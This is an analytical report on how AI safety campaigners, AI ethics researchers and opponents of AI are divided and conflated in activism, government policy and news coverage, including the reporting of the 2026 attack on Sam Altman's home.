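Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people who identify with the AI safety community have increasingly split into two camps. One wants to build superintelligence safely. Its members typically consider it inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first. The other camp wants nobody to race to build it, because it could escape control, destroy freedom or cause extinction.

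Tegmark's main evidence is a pair of public statements. People from both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 his institute organised another calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, as a signatory. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

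A missing signature is imperfect evidence of what someone believes. Tegmark himself mentions a person at a top AI company who would have signed but feared the effect on his career. The executives may also have objected to the wording or the organiser.

Tegmark finds that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines. The second camp isn't opposed to AI as such. It would allow controllable tools for science and medicine, and in principle even superintelligence if it met the standards. *March to Stop Superintelligence* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) calls for an international treaty banning superintelligence, on the grounds that anyone who built it with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth.

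Two camps are again too few to cover the range of views. In an informal poll of effective altruists, 13% wanted AGI never to be built and 5% wanted to accelerate it in a safe American laboratory. Most of the rest wanted a pause now (26%), a pause once AI passed some threshold (21%) or other regulation (31%). Only 39 people voted, so the percentages mean little, but the poll does show that some people hold positions in between. Executives who want to build superintelligence, but more slowly, don't fit comfortably in either camp either. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development to keep AI under human control.

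Because of this split, people who work on "AI safety" don't share a single demand. Some are helping companies build superintelligence, while others are campaigning to make that illegal. The claim that AI safety people want to stop AI is roughly true of the campaigners, at least for the most advanced systems, but not of those helping companies.

Tegmark says that most people, including top decision-makers, don't know about the split. They ask him whether he wants to "accelerate or decelerate", as if one had to be for AI or against it. He is describing people he has met, not a sample of the public.

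### Whether to build a broad coalition

If most people support regulation but few are thinking mainly about extinction, safety campaigners have to decide whether to recruit people who are worried about something else. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator who shares many of the safety movement's aims, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that they should not try to build a popular movement at all.

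He expects that organisers could attract enough members only by appealing to fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, and to dislike of technology companies. These concerns would then take over, because it is hard to keep a movement focused on catastrophic risk. Useful safety policies change with the technology. A pause at the level of GPT-4 might have made sense in 2023 but would be unworkable now, and members who had marched for it would feel betrayed if their leaders dropped it. Safety campaigners also cannot see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose.

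Leicht thinks the attempt would also undermine the credibility that AI safety experts already have and the public's unprompted support for regulation. When the US Senate considered a ban on state AI laws, 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition, led by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, was genuine. If safety funders had organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturf, meaning a campaign that only pretends to come from ordinary people. He would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency, such as young people, artists or workers.

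Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with left-wing groups, told Transformer that this attitude was typical of AI safety's "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI in some form, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The industry has far more money. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks that safety campaigners can't match such power by persuasion and need allies who have power of their own. He says that conversations about extinction won't get hundreds of people to a protest.

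John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to approach people worried about their children, their jobs or a data centre near a school, and to recruit them as messengers in their own communities.

McCoy and Sherman assume that these other worries lead to the same conclusion. McCoy sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of unaccountable billionaires concentrating power. That is only part of what safety researchers fear. A publicly owned laboratory, answerable to an elected parliament, would resolve McCoy's concern but could still build a system that nobody knew how to control.

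Sherman's claim is easier to test, because it depends on whether people recruited over jobs or copyright come to care about extinction. There is little evidence either way. An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI expected such people to do so, much as some people become vegans for environmental reasons and later accept the moral argument. The organiser persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. This is an anecdote about a single post to one group, but it shows that a shared opponent is not always enough to recruit people.

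Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, is a more encouraging case for Sherman. In December 2025 he was talking mostly about work, asking what billionaires would do "when people have no jobs" (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). By September 2026 he was warning that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control. But in between, the summer had been full of alarming news about AI, and he had met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, at their institute in Berkeley. That meeting was a private briefing from experts, the method Leicht prefers.

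PauseAI's leaders offer a third answer, a mass movement with a single demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes agree with Leicht that a movement could drift or become anti-AI. Their safeguards include a charter that binds local chapters, approved messages, a licence to use the name, which the central organisation can withdraw, and a refusal to associate with "general anti-AI sentiment". They would also see it as a warning sign if supporters described themselves in anti-technology terms. They do not speak for PauseAI US, which has separate leaders and a different approach.

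They have some evidence that politicians need public pressure. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged, but they also say a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". People who joined to pause AI might not follow them to something else, which is the weakness Leicht identified.

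The narrow approach has drawn small crowds so far. Da Rui and Fournes describe a London protest with 300 participants as the largest AI safety protest to date. This fits McCoy's prediction, but PauseAI's size may also reflect its budget, as it has spent only about $600,000 since 2023. Da Rui and Fournes wrote their post to raise money, so they have a reason to emphasise the small budget.

Even PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* tells spokespeople to start with "what people already see", such as AI writing emails and replacing customer service staff, rather than with science fiction. They are supposed to move on to superintelligence afterwards. A listener who leaves before then would reasonably conclude that PauseAI campaigns about jobs.

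### What happened to Humans First

The history of Humans First is a test of two of Leicht's warnings. The group first presented itself as nonpartisan and hired organisers from the left and the right. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, McCoy had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, while Amy Kremer, who was in charge of conservative coalitions, had co-founded Women for Trump. Kremer became chair in April 2026. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes her focus as mobilising conservatives against AI companies, and says the organisation was nonpartisan when she was recruited. If it has since become a conservative group, it has drifted towards a party rather than the environmental and labour issues that Leicht had in mind.

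The charge of astroturfing also came quickly. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to Humans First, alleges that two employees of the Center for AI Safety set up the group without disclosing its links to effective altruism. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Opponents did look for the funders, as Leicht had predicted. It is unknown whether the charge changed any politician's mind, but it did not stop prominent conservatives from joining later events.

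### One word, several demands

A conflationary alliance is a coalition held together by a word that its members understand differently. For example, a parent, a general and a safety researcher might all sign a petition for "safe AI". The parent means a chatbot that won't encourage a child to harm herself, the general means weapons that obey orders, and the researcher means systems that cannot escape human control. They have little reason to ask what the others mean, because someone who disliked the answer might withdraw their signature.

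When people asked Tegmark why the 2025 superintelligence statement didn't define its terms as a law would, he replied that precise wording could wait until there was the political will for a ban. He pointed out that lawmakers agreed to prohibit child pornography before experts settled the exact definitions. This is a good defence of vague wording when people want roughly the same thing and have yet to work out the details, but not when they want different things.

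PauseAI's motto is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", so members may fear extinction, cyberattacks or damage to democracy as long as they all want the same pause. Like most political coalitions, the group asks people to agree on a demand but lets them differ about the reasons, which is the reverse of a conflationary alliance.

But people who agree on a demand can also end up divided over it. This could happen to three people who campaign together for a moratorium on new data centres. Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI* (2025) reports that Sanders wanted lawmakers to think seriously about one.

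| Member | Why they want the moratorium | What would satisfy them instead |
|---|---|---|
| Local resident | Water use and electricity bills | A company that pays for its own power and recycles its water |
| Office worker | Fear of losing her job to AI | Retraining, income support or limits on automation |
| Safety campaigner | Less computing power for training advanced systems | A binding limit on the systems themselves |

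A company that met the resident's conditions could build its data centre and train any AI model it liked there. The resident would have no reason to keep campaigning, and the safety campaigner would have gained only a delay. If the company built in another country, the resident would also be satisfied, but the office worker and the safety campaigner would be no better off. Only a national or international moratorium would do much for all three.

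Politicians already offer such partial concessions. In mid-September the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to protect Americans from higher energy costs caused by data centres. The bill would address one of the most common objections among Gallup's respondents but do nothing about loss of control. Leicht had warned that much AI policy responds well to "people want AI regulation" without making AI safer, and this bill is a clear example. McCoy could reply that Congress would have written the same bill without safety campaigners, which is why he wants them involved.

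The Future of Life Institute brought together a broad coalition at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. WKAR reports that nearly 300 people attended. The speakers and guests included Sanders, Bannon, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and said he hoped Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI.

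Bannon, who spoke next, told the audience, "We're not doomers". He attacked the arrogance of technology leaders and called for curbs on any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China. He also wanted Chinese nationals removed from American AI laboratories. WKAR concludes that the two men showed little sign of agreeing on regulation.

Bannon and Sanders agree more than this suggests. Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and although Sanders's prohibition would be permanent, both would forbid building it now. China is the harder problem. The United States signed treaties with the Soviet Union while refusing to sell it technology, but a pause on AI would require inspectors to check that both sides were complying, and a movement that wants no exchange of knowledge with China may not accept that.

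These disagreements were public, so the assembly isn't a pure case of a conflationary alliance. Other conservatives have been just as frank. In TheBlaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a columnist who has opposed Sanders on health care and climate policy summarised their position as "Different policies, same fears". The Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the declaration, said publicly that the liability provisions would need more work before they could become policy.

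"Safety" fits the definition better than "pro-human" does. In 2023, people who wanted to build superintelligence could sign the same statement as those who wanted to ban it. Their disagreement became clear only when Tegmark's institute asked them to support a ban.

The assembly attracted national coverage and politicians from both sides, which is much of what McCoy and Sherman hope to gain from a coalition. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, though that doesn't show that the event persuaded her. It is less clear which message reached people who weren't there. The headline of CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) said the two men were talking about making AI "humans first", which is also the name of Kremer's organisation, so readers could easily mistake the two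 campaigns for one.

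## How do companies, politicians and governments use the labels?

In the best-known examples, investors and executives who oppose regulation tend to treat AI safety and AI ethics as one thing, while governments have separated the two when deciding who should work on what. Most of these speakers seem to know the difference, so the merging seems deliberate.

### One campaign with twelve names

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), merges the labels most broadly. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the firm published in October 2023, has a section headed "The Enemy" that lists twelve names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life over six decades. The list begins with "existential risk" and includes "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse and harmful content off online platforms), "tech ethics", sustainability,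 social responsibility, risk management and de-growth.

Andreessen adds that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". AI safety and AI ethics took their present form only about a decade ago, so he must mean that one old hostility to technology keeps returning under new names. This account of where the ideas come from conflicts with Torres's view that AI safety and accelerationism share their origins. But Andreessen also believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". To someone who believes that, people's reasons for wanting to slow AI may not matter much.

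Four months earlier, in a June 2023 essay also published by a16z, Andreessen had addressed the "AI doomer" risks separately, starting with the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity. According to Fortune (2023), he also attacked as a "doomer" myth the idea that AI might harm society through hate speech and misinformation. This extends "doomer" to people who think talk of extinction is a distraction. Still, he evidently knew that these were different fears, so he probably didn't merge them in October out of ignorance.

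### An "anti-AI" bill and a "doomer narrative"

SB 1047, a California bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The newsletter From the New World called it "California's anti-AI bill". One newsletter is weak evidence that critics in general used the phrase, and some of the opponents it quotes had narrower objections. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley compared the bill to science fiction but thought a bill about specific near-term harms would be more useful. He opposed a safety law but left room for an ethics law, so his position was not a general defence of AI against its opponents.

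The newsletter's author did have reasons to look beyond the bill's text. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and the author says the wider movement had pushed for a pause in AI research and then began to present the bill as a measure against bioterrorism. The author also quotes a claim by MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky started, that many people at other safety organisations agree with it but give "the watered-down version of the message" in public. Leahy and Gabe made a similar complaint from inside the movement. But even if some sponsors privately hoped to stop AI, companies would only have had to do what the bill required.

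From the New World defines AI safety as the "fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". This definition could place almost anyone who wants to regulate AI in the safety movement, even people who have never heard of the movement.

In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026), an episode of the podcast No Priors released on 8 January, one of the hosts complained about extreme claims, such as that nobody will be able to work again or that a "God AI" will solve every problem. Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this "extremely hurtful" and, in TechSpot's wording, blamed "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative". His remarks were narrower than Futurism's report of them, which had him blaming "doomers" for the public backlash against AI, as he has a reputation for doing.

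Huang was talking mainly about policy and investment. He said that chief executives and people with doctorates describe the end of the world to officials who don't know the technology well, and that pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. He did not claim that doomers had turned the public against AI, and he accepted that they say "very sensible things". Gizmodo presented his targets as people who warn of job losses and surveillance. That also goes beyond what he said, although the host's list had included jobs.

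By July, Huang was dismissing both fears together. He told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. Pairing the two predictions encourages listeners to link them, although it isn't conflation in itself, since a person can consistently reject both.

He also has his own definition of "safety". On the podcast he argued that the first part of safety is performance, meaning that a product should work as advertised. He said people don't judge a car's safety first by whether somebody might use it as a missile. Many of the people who told Civiqs that AI was unsafe because it makes mistakes would probably agree. But under this definition, almost any improvement in AI counts as safety work. The definition also leaves out the case that worries safety researchers most, a system that performs very well at something nobody should be doing.

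Huang has money at stake because fewer restrictions mean more chip sales, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist", which he could be even with a financial interest.

### Whether different fears lead to the same rules

Critics who merge safety with ethics often argue that the motive doesn't matter, because fears about either lead to the same regulation. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the drive to regulate AI with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. His modern example is the American banking law of 2010. Reformers wanted to restrain the big banks, but the banks shaped the law and are now much larger than before. He thinks sincere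 reformers, even when right, give cover to companies that want rules to keep out competitors.

On this account, companies that stand to gain from regulation benefit as much from sincere campaigners who fear extinction as from those who fear hate speech. Huang has made a similar charge, telling Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". He named no companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both urged the US government to take the risks of the most advanced AI systems seriously.

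A start-up with three employees that wants to publish a model might face two proposed laws. One, a typical safety demand, would make it test whether the model helps people build biological weapons, and the other, a typical ethics demand, would make it document its training data. The founders would have to hire a lawyer for either, while a large competitor would already have a legal department. The founders could understand the quarrel between the two fields and still see no reason to care about it.

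The argument fails when the rules differ in whom they cover or what they prevent. SB 1047 applied to the largest models, so it would not have covered most start-ups' own models, whereas a rule on training data could apply to everyone. A company could also document all its training data and still build a system it couldn't control.

Andreessen's other reason concerns free speech. According to Fortune, he accused a small group of "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on a technology that he expects to become "the control layer for everything in the world". This concern connects the two fields, because blocking instructions for making a pathogen and blocking insults both require somebody to decide what a chatbot may not say, and whoever decides could later use the same power for something else.

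### Two governments drop the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

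Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a fuller explanation ten days later, in which he assigned ethics and safety to different officials and dismissed neither. He wrote that other parts of his department handled bias and discrimination, for example through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also cited a warning from the 2025 international AI safety report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release had not mentioned risks from the models themselves.

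Officials seem to have sorted the risks by whether they involve crime or national security, which does not quite match the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Fraud and child abuse images are harms of systems already in use, but they went to a new criminal misuse team inside the institute.

People disagreed about whether the institute's work had changed. Kyle said it "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI", which is wrong about the last item. UKAuthority reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on using data and AI for the good of society, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, thought the government was shifting from "safety" to "national security".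 Kyle had an obvious interest in playing down the change, but the AI Security Institute still describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

The United States renamed its own institute less than four months later. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example.

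Lutnick accused the old AI safety institute of "censorship", a charge people usually make about content rules rather than efforts to prevent disasters. The US Department of Commerce then told the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all familiar subjects in AI safety. Lutnick therefore separated AI safety from content rules when he assigned the new centre's work, although he had blurred them in his criticism of the old institute.

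In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. The centre's list of duties supports both views, because it still tests for dangerous capabilities but must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

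| Official act | Main concern | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Left to other officials | Kyle mentions risks from the models themselves |
| US renaming, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Not mentioned, though Lutnick attacks "censorship" | Not mentioned |
| US order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Accuracy and neutrality of models the government buys | Blamed on progressive ideology | Not mentioned |

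### What the "woke AI" order objects to

Donald Trump signed the order in the table's last row, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. In it, he calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". The phrase echoes the debate about extinction, but Trump's examples are about accuracy and fairness. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them.

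The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not apply to models sold to other customers, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications and evaluations. DAIR demanded similar disclosure in 2023, but for very different reasons.

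The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) said that Trump was protecting Americans from "biased AI outputs". An ethics researcher could use the same phrase to mean something different. Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that distort AI, whereas many ethics researchers treat them as part of the problem to be solved. Trump was rejecting one kind of AI ethics and replacing it with a rival view of bias. The order does not cover privacy or working conditions, which are also part of AI ethics.

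These documents contain little evidence for Krueger's accusation that the administration ties AI safety to "wokeness". The order never mentions AI safety as a field, and Lutnick's remark about censorship comes closest. Speeches and interviews might contain more evidence, since officials tend to be more careful in legal texts.

### Why David Sacks singled out safety advocates

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, repeatedly attacked effective altruists and AI safety advocates. This puzzled some observers, because groups worried about jobs or children are often more hostile to AI. In an essay written after July 2025, Leicht describes safety advocates as perhaps the most pro-technology opponents of the "tech right", his name for the technology investors and executives allied with Trump.

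Leicht thinks Sacks's attacks on the AI safety movement stem partly from old disputes within Silicon Valley and partly from the movement's own overreach and hasty political alliances. He considers a third reason underrated, which is that the Republican Party contained no effective altruists or "AI safety senators", so Sacks could attack the movement without offending an ally. If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs and mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would have questioned his place in the White House. The tech right could not risk that fight, because it brings the party money and expertise but very few voters.

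Leicht infers this from incentives and cites no private remarks by Sacks to confirm it. He also wanted safety advocates and the tech right to make a deal, which gave him a reason to attribute the attacks to tactics rather than conviction. His claim about senators is a little too simple. In the same essay, he mentions safety proposals in a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, though he doubts that such commitments would survive the experience of governing.

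If Leicht is right, Sacks distinguished between the groups better than most people do, since he had to know which one had no support in his party. The tactic should also work less well as conservatives such as Bannon begin to argue against superintelligence.

### Whether the labels reach the public

These examples show how elites use the labels, but not whether the public has adopted the same usage or changed its mind because of it. Futurism set Huang's complaint beside an Economist/YouGov poll in which 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but we can't tell from that result where they got that opinion. Futurism suggested several other sources, including pollution from a data centre in Memphis, scams, lost jobs and AI executives' talk of extinction.

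Few Americans volunteer loss of control as their main worry about AI, which also makes it less likely that doomers created the backlash. Doomers could still have contributed to a vaguer unease, but most people explain their unease by pointing to something more immediate in their own lives.

Official language may sometimes follow public opinion instead of leading it. The Civiqs survey, in which people on both the left and the right complained about politics in AI, began more than three months before Trump signed his order. Some respondents may have been repeating what politicians and commentators had said about "woke" AI, but people on the left are unlikely to have got their complaints from Trump.

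## How do news media present the three positions?

Most AI news is about business and has little to do with any of the three positions. When journalists write about AI's dangers, they mention jobs, deception, privacy and bias much more often than extinction. Researchers have counted these subjects in tens of thousands of articles, but none of the large studies from 2025 and 2026 seems to measure how often journalists present AI safety advocates, ethics researchers or opponents of AI, or to examine whether journalists distinguish between them.

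### What AI stories are about

Researchers study news coverage through content analysis, which means sorting stories into categories by fixed rules and counting them. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found AI in about 10% of stories and climate change in about 2%. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT launched, and that articles came to link AI more closely with danger.

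Much of the coverage is still favourable. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations clients. She classed 47% as positive, down from 57% in 2025. The leading storyline was AI as a "productivity miracle", followed by the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. She also tracked the storyline of AI as an existential threat, but it was not among the top four.

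The fall from 57% to 47% may partly reflect a change in the countries covered. The 2025 study covered 37 markets, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), and the new one covers 45. The new figures also end in June, before the summer's news about systems going rogue.

Studies using other methods also find that coverage centres on business. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* sorted coverage into 24 broad frames and found that the "techno-capitalist" frame dominates worldwide. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), human coders judged 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies to be positive.

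The most detailed figures on news coverage of AI's dangers are older, covering January 2022 to October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI and sort those effects into categories, and an article could count in more than one category.

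| Risk | Share of articles reporting negative effects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election deception, weakened journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, damage to mental health or creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
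| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, mining |

The 7.2% is a share of the stories about harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, or 3% of the whole collection. The environmental share was also low, but the articles predate this year's fights over data centres and may be a poor guide to current coverage.

Two of the researchers had coded 1,060 effects by hand, and GPT-4o put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. It did so badly on some categories that Allaham and colleagues reported only six of their 12, leaving out AI governance and the concentration of power, among others. Their study therefore can't show how often the news treated AI as a question of regulation.

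### How the categories mix the positions

Content analysts often use categories that cut across AI safety and AI ethics. Content safety, for example, covers both sexual deepfakes and instructions for biological weapons. Sanchis lists "ethical concerns" as the largest group of objections to AI (32%), but she counts three standard subjects of AI ethics separately: privacy (8%), surveillance (6%) and bias (3%). She also calls every item on the list an objection "to AI", which makes a complaint about copyright look like opposition to the technology.

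A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries over the same period and uses a list of risks compiled at MIT. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles that reported negative effects. These stories tended to be about unreliable systems in left-leaning outlets, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break, and about extinction or losing control of civilisation in right-leaning ones. Readers would therefore come across different meanings of "AI safety" depending on the outlet.

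Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets differed even more sharply in their coverage of discrimination, which appeared in 36.1% of the right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of the left-leaning outlets'. Right-leaning outlets complained about an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots slanted against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The higher percentage among right-leaning outlets therefore doesn't necessarily mean that conservative journalists care more about AI ethics. The examples are also more informative than the exact percentages, because only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets and the researchers could not collect stories behind paywalls.

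In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) merge the three positions by design. They had two language models state the moral of 8,924 AI articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They then grouped many of these morals under either "innovation" or "caution", which covers risk, ethics, regulation and harm. Any critical story by a safety advocate, an ethics researcher or an opponent of AI would probably count as caution.

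Their comparison still helps test whether North American journalists are especially hostile to AI. The models classed 33.1% of North American AI stories as negative, at least twice the share in any other region, but they classed a larger share, 40.8%, of the North American stories that were not mainly about AI as negative. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI stories than elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative each story was. So most of the difference seems to come from North American news being gloomier generally. However, the comparison stories all contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so they are not a sample of all news.

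*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that Gilardi and colleagues identified four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism. The first two roughly correspond to safety and ethics, but none of the four covers people who reject AI altogether. Anthis and colleagues studied millions of newspaper articles and tweets and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They describe the main moral debate as whether to slow AI down or speed it up, which puts safety campaigners, illustrators who hate image generators and residents opposed to a data centre on the same side.

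### What readers make of it

If the coding is reliable, content analysis can show what outlets printed, but not who read a story or what they concluded. A researcher might code an article about a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition as "discrimination", while a reader might decide that the technology is racist, that the police are careless, or that nobody should use AI at all.

The CARMA research includes a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, whose views did not simply follow the news. Public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% between 2025 and 2026, while Sanchis found fewer signs of trust in the coverage. More than a third of respondents were to some degree comfortable with autonomous weapons, although coverage of them was overwhelmingly negative. Sanchis suggests that people increasingly judge AI by their own experience of it, which is plausible but was not tested by the survey.

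Existential risk was the subject of 7% of harm stories, and 8% of Civiqs respondents gave autonomous AI as their reason for calling AI unsafe. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the articles came from 27 countries and the answers came from Americans at a different time. Even if the two figures are related, that would not show that the news caused the worry, since journalists also write about what their readers already fear.

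The people quoted in news stories may affect public understanding as much as the topics covered. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage that Sanchis studied, though the public ranked them among the least trusted sources on AI. A reader who hears about AI's dangers mostly from executives could easily think AI safety is a company policy and never learn that some campaigners want to stop those companies.

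### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. He had written essays about AI causing human extinction and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over about two years.

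In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the violence and objected to commentators who had called the accused man a "PauseAI activist". By July, a judge had only set a date for a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health, so any explanation of his motive is provisional.

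Ten outlets described the attack in very different ways. They are an illustration and not a sample, and some are small.

On the first day, when nobody outside the investigation knew the motive, some outlets presented the attack on Sam Altman's home as what this report calls opposition to AI. The News International's *Man arrested for allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house* said that the motive was unknown, but also mentioned OpenAI's deal with the US military and a poll on AI's unpopularity. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* connected the attack with anger over jobs, the environment and energy bills.

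Once reporters found the suspect's writing, they explained the attack on Sam Altman's home mainly by his fear that AI could cause human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quoted his essay "A Eulogy for Man", and eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quoted his description of AI development as "a race to the grave". Fortune (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in a headline. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, included a remark that it is "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank", which treats him as part of a movement.

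Other outlets put the attempted firebombing in a wider context. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), in the newsletter jasmi.news, discussed the attack alongside one in Indiana, where somebody fired 13 shots at a councilman's home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". It calls the common element "AI populism", the view that AI is a project an elite is forcing on everyone else.

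Grouping the two attacks has some basis, although it merges a fear of extinction with a local planning dispute. In his essay, the suspect blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for the danger, so he seems to have combined a typical safety fear with a typical populist grievance. The labels "AI doomer" and "AI backlash" each cover only one of these, the fear and the grievance respectively.

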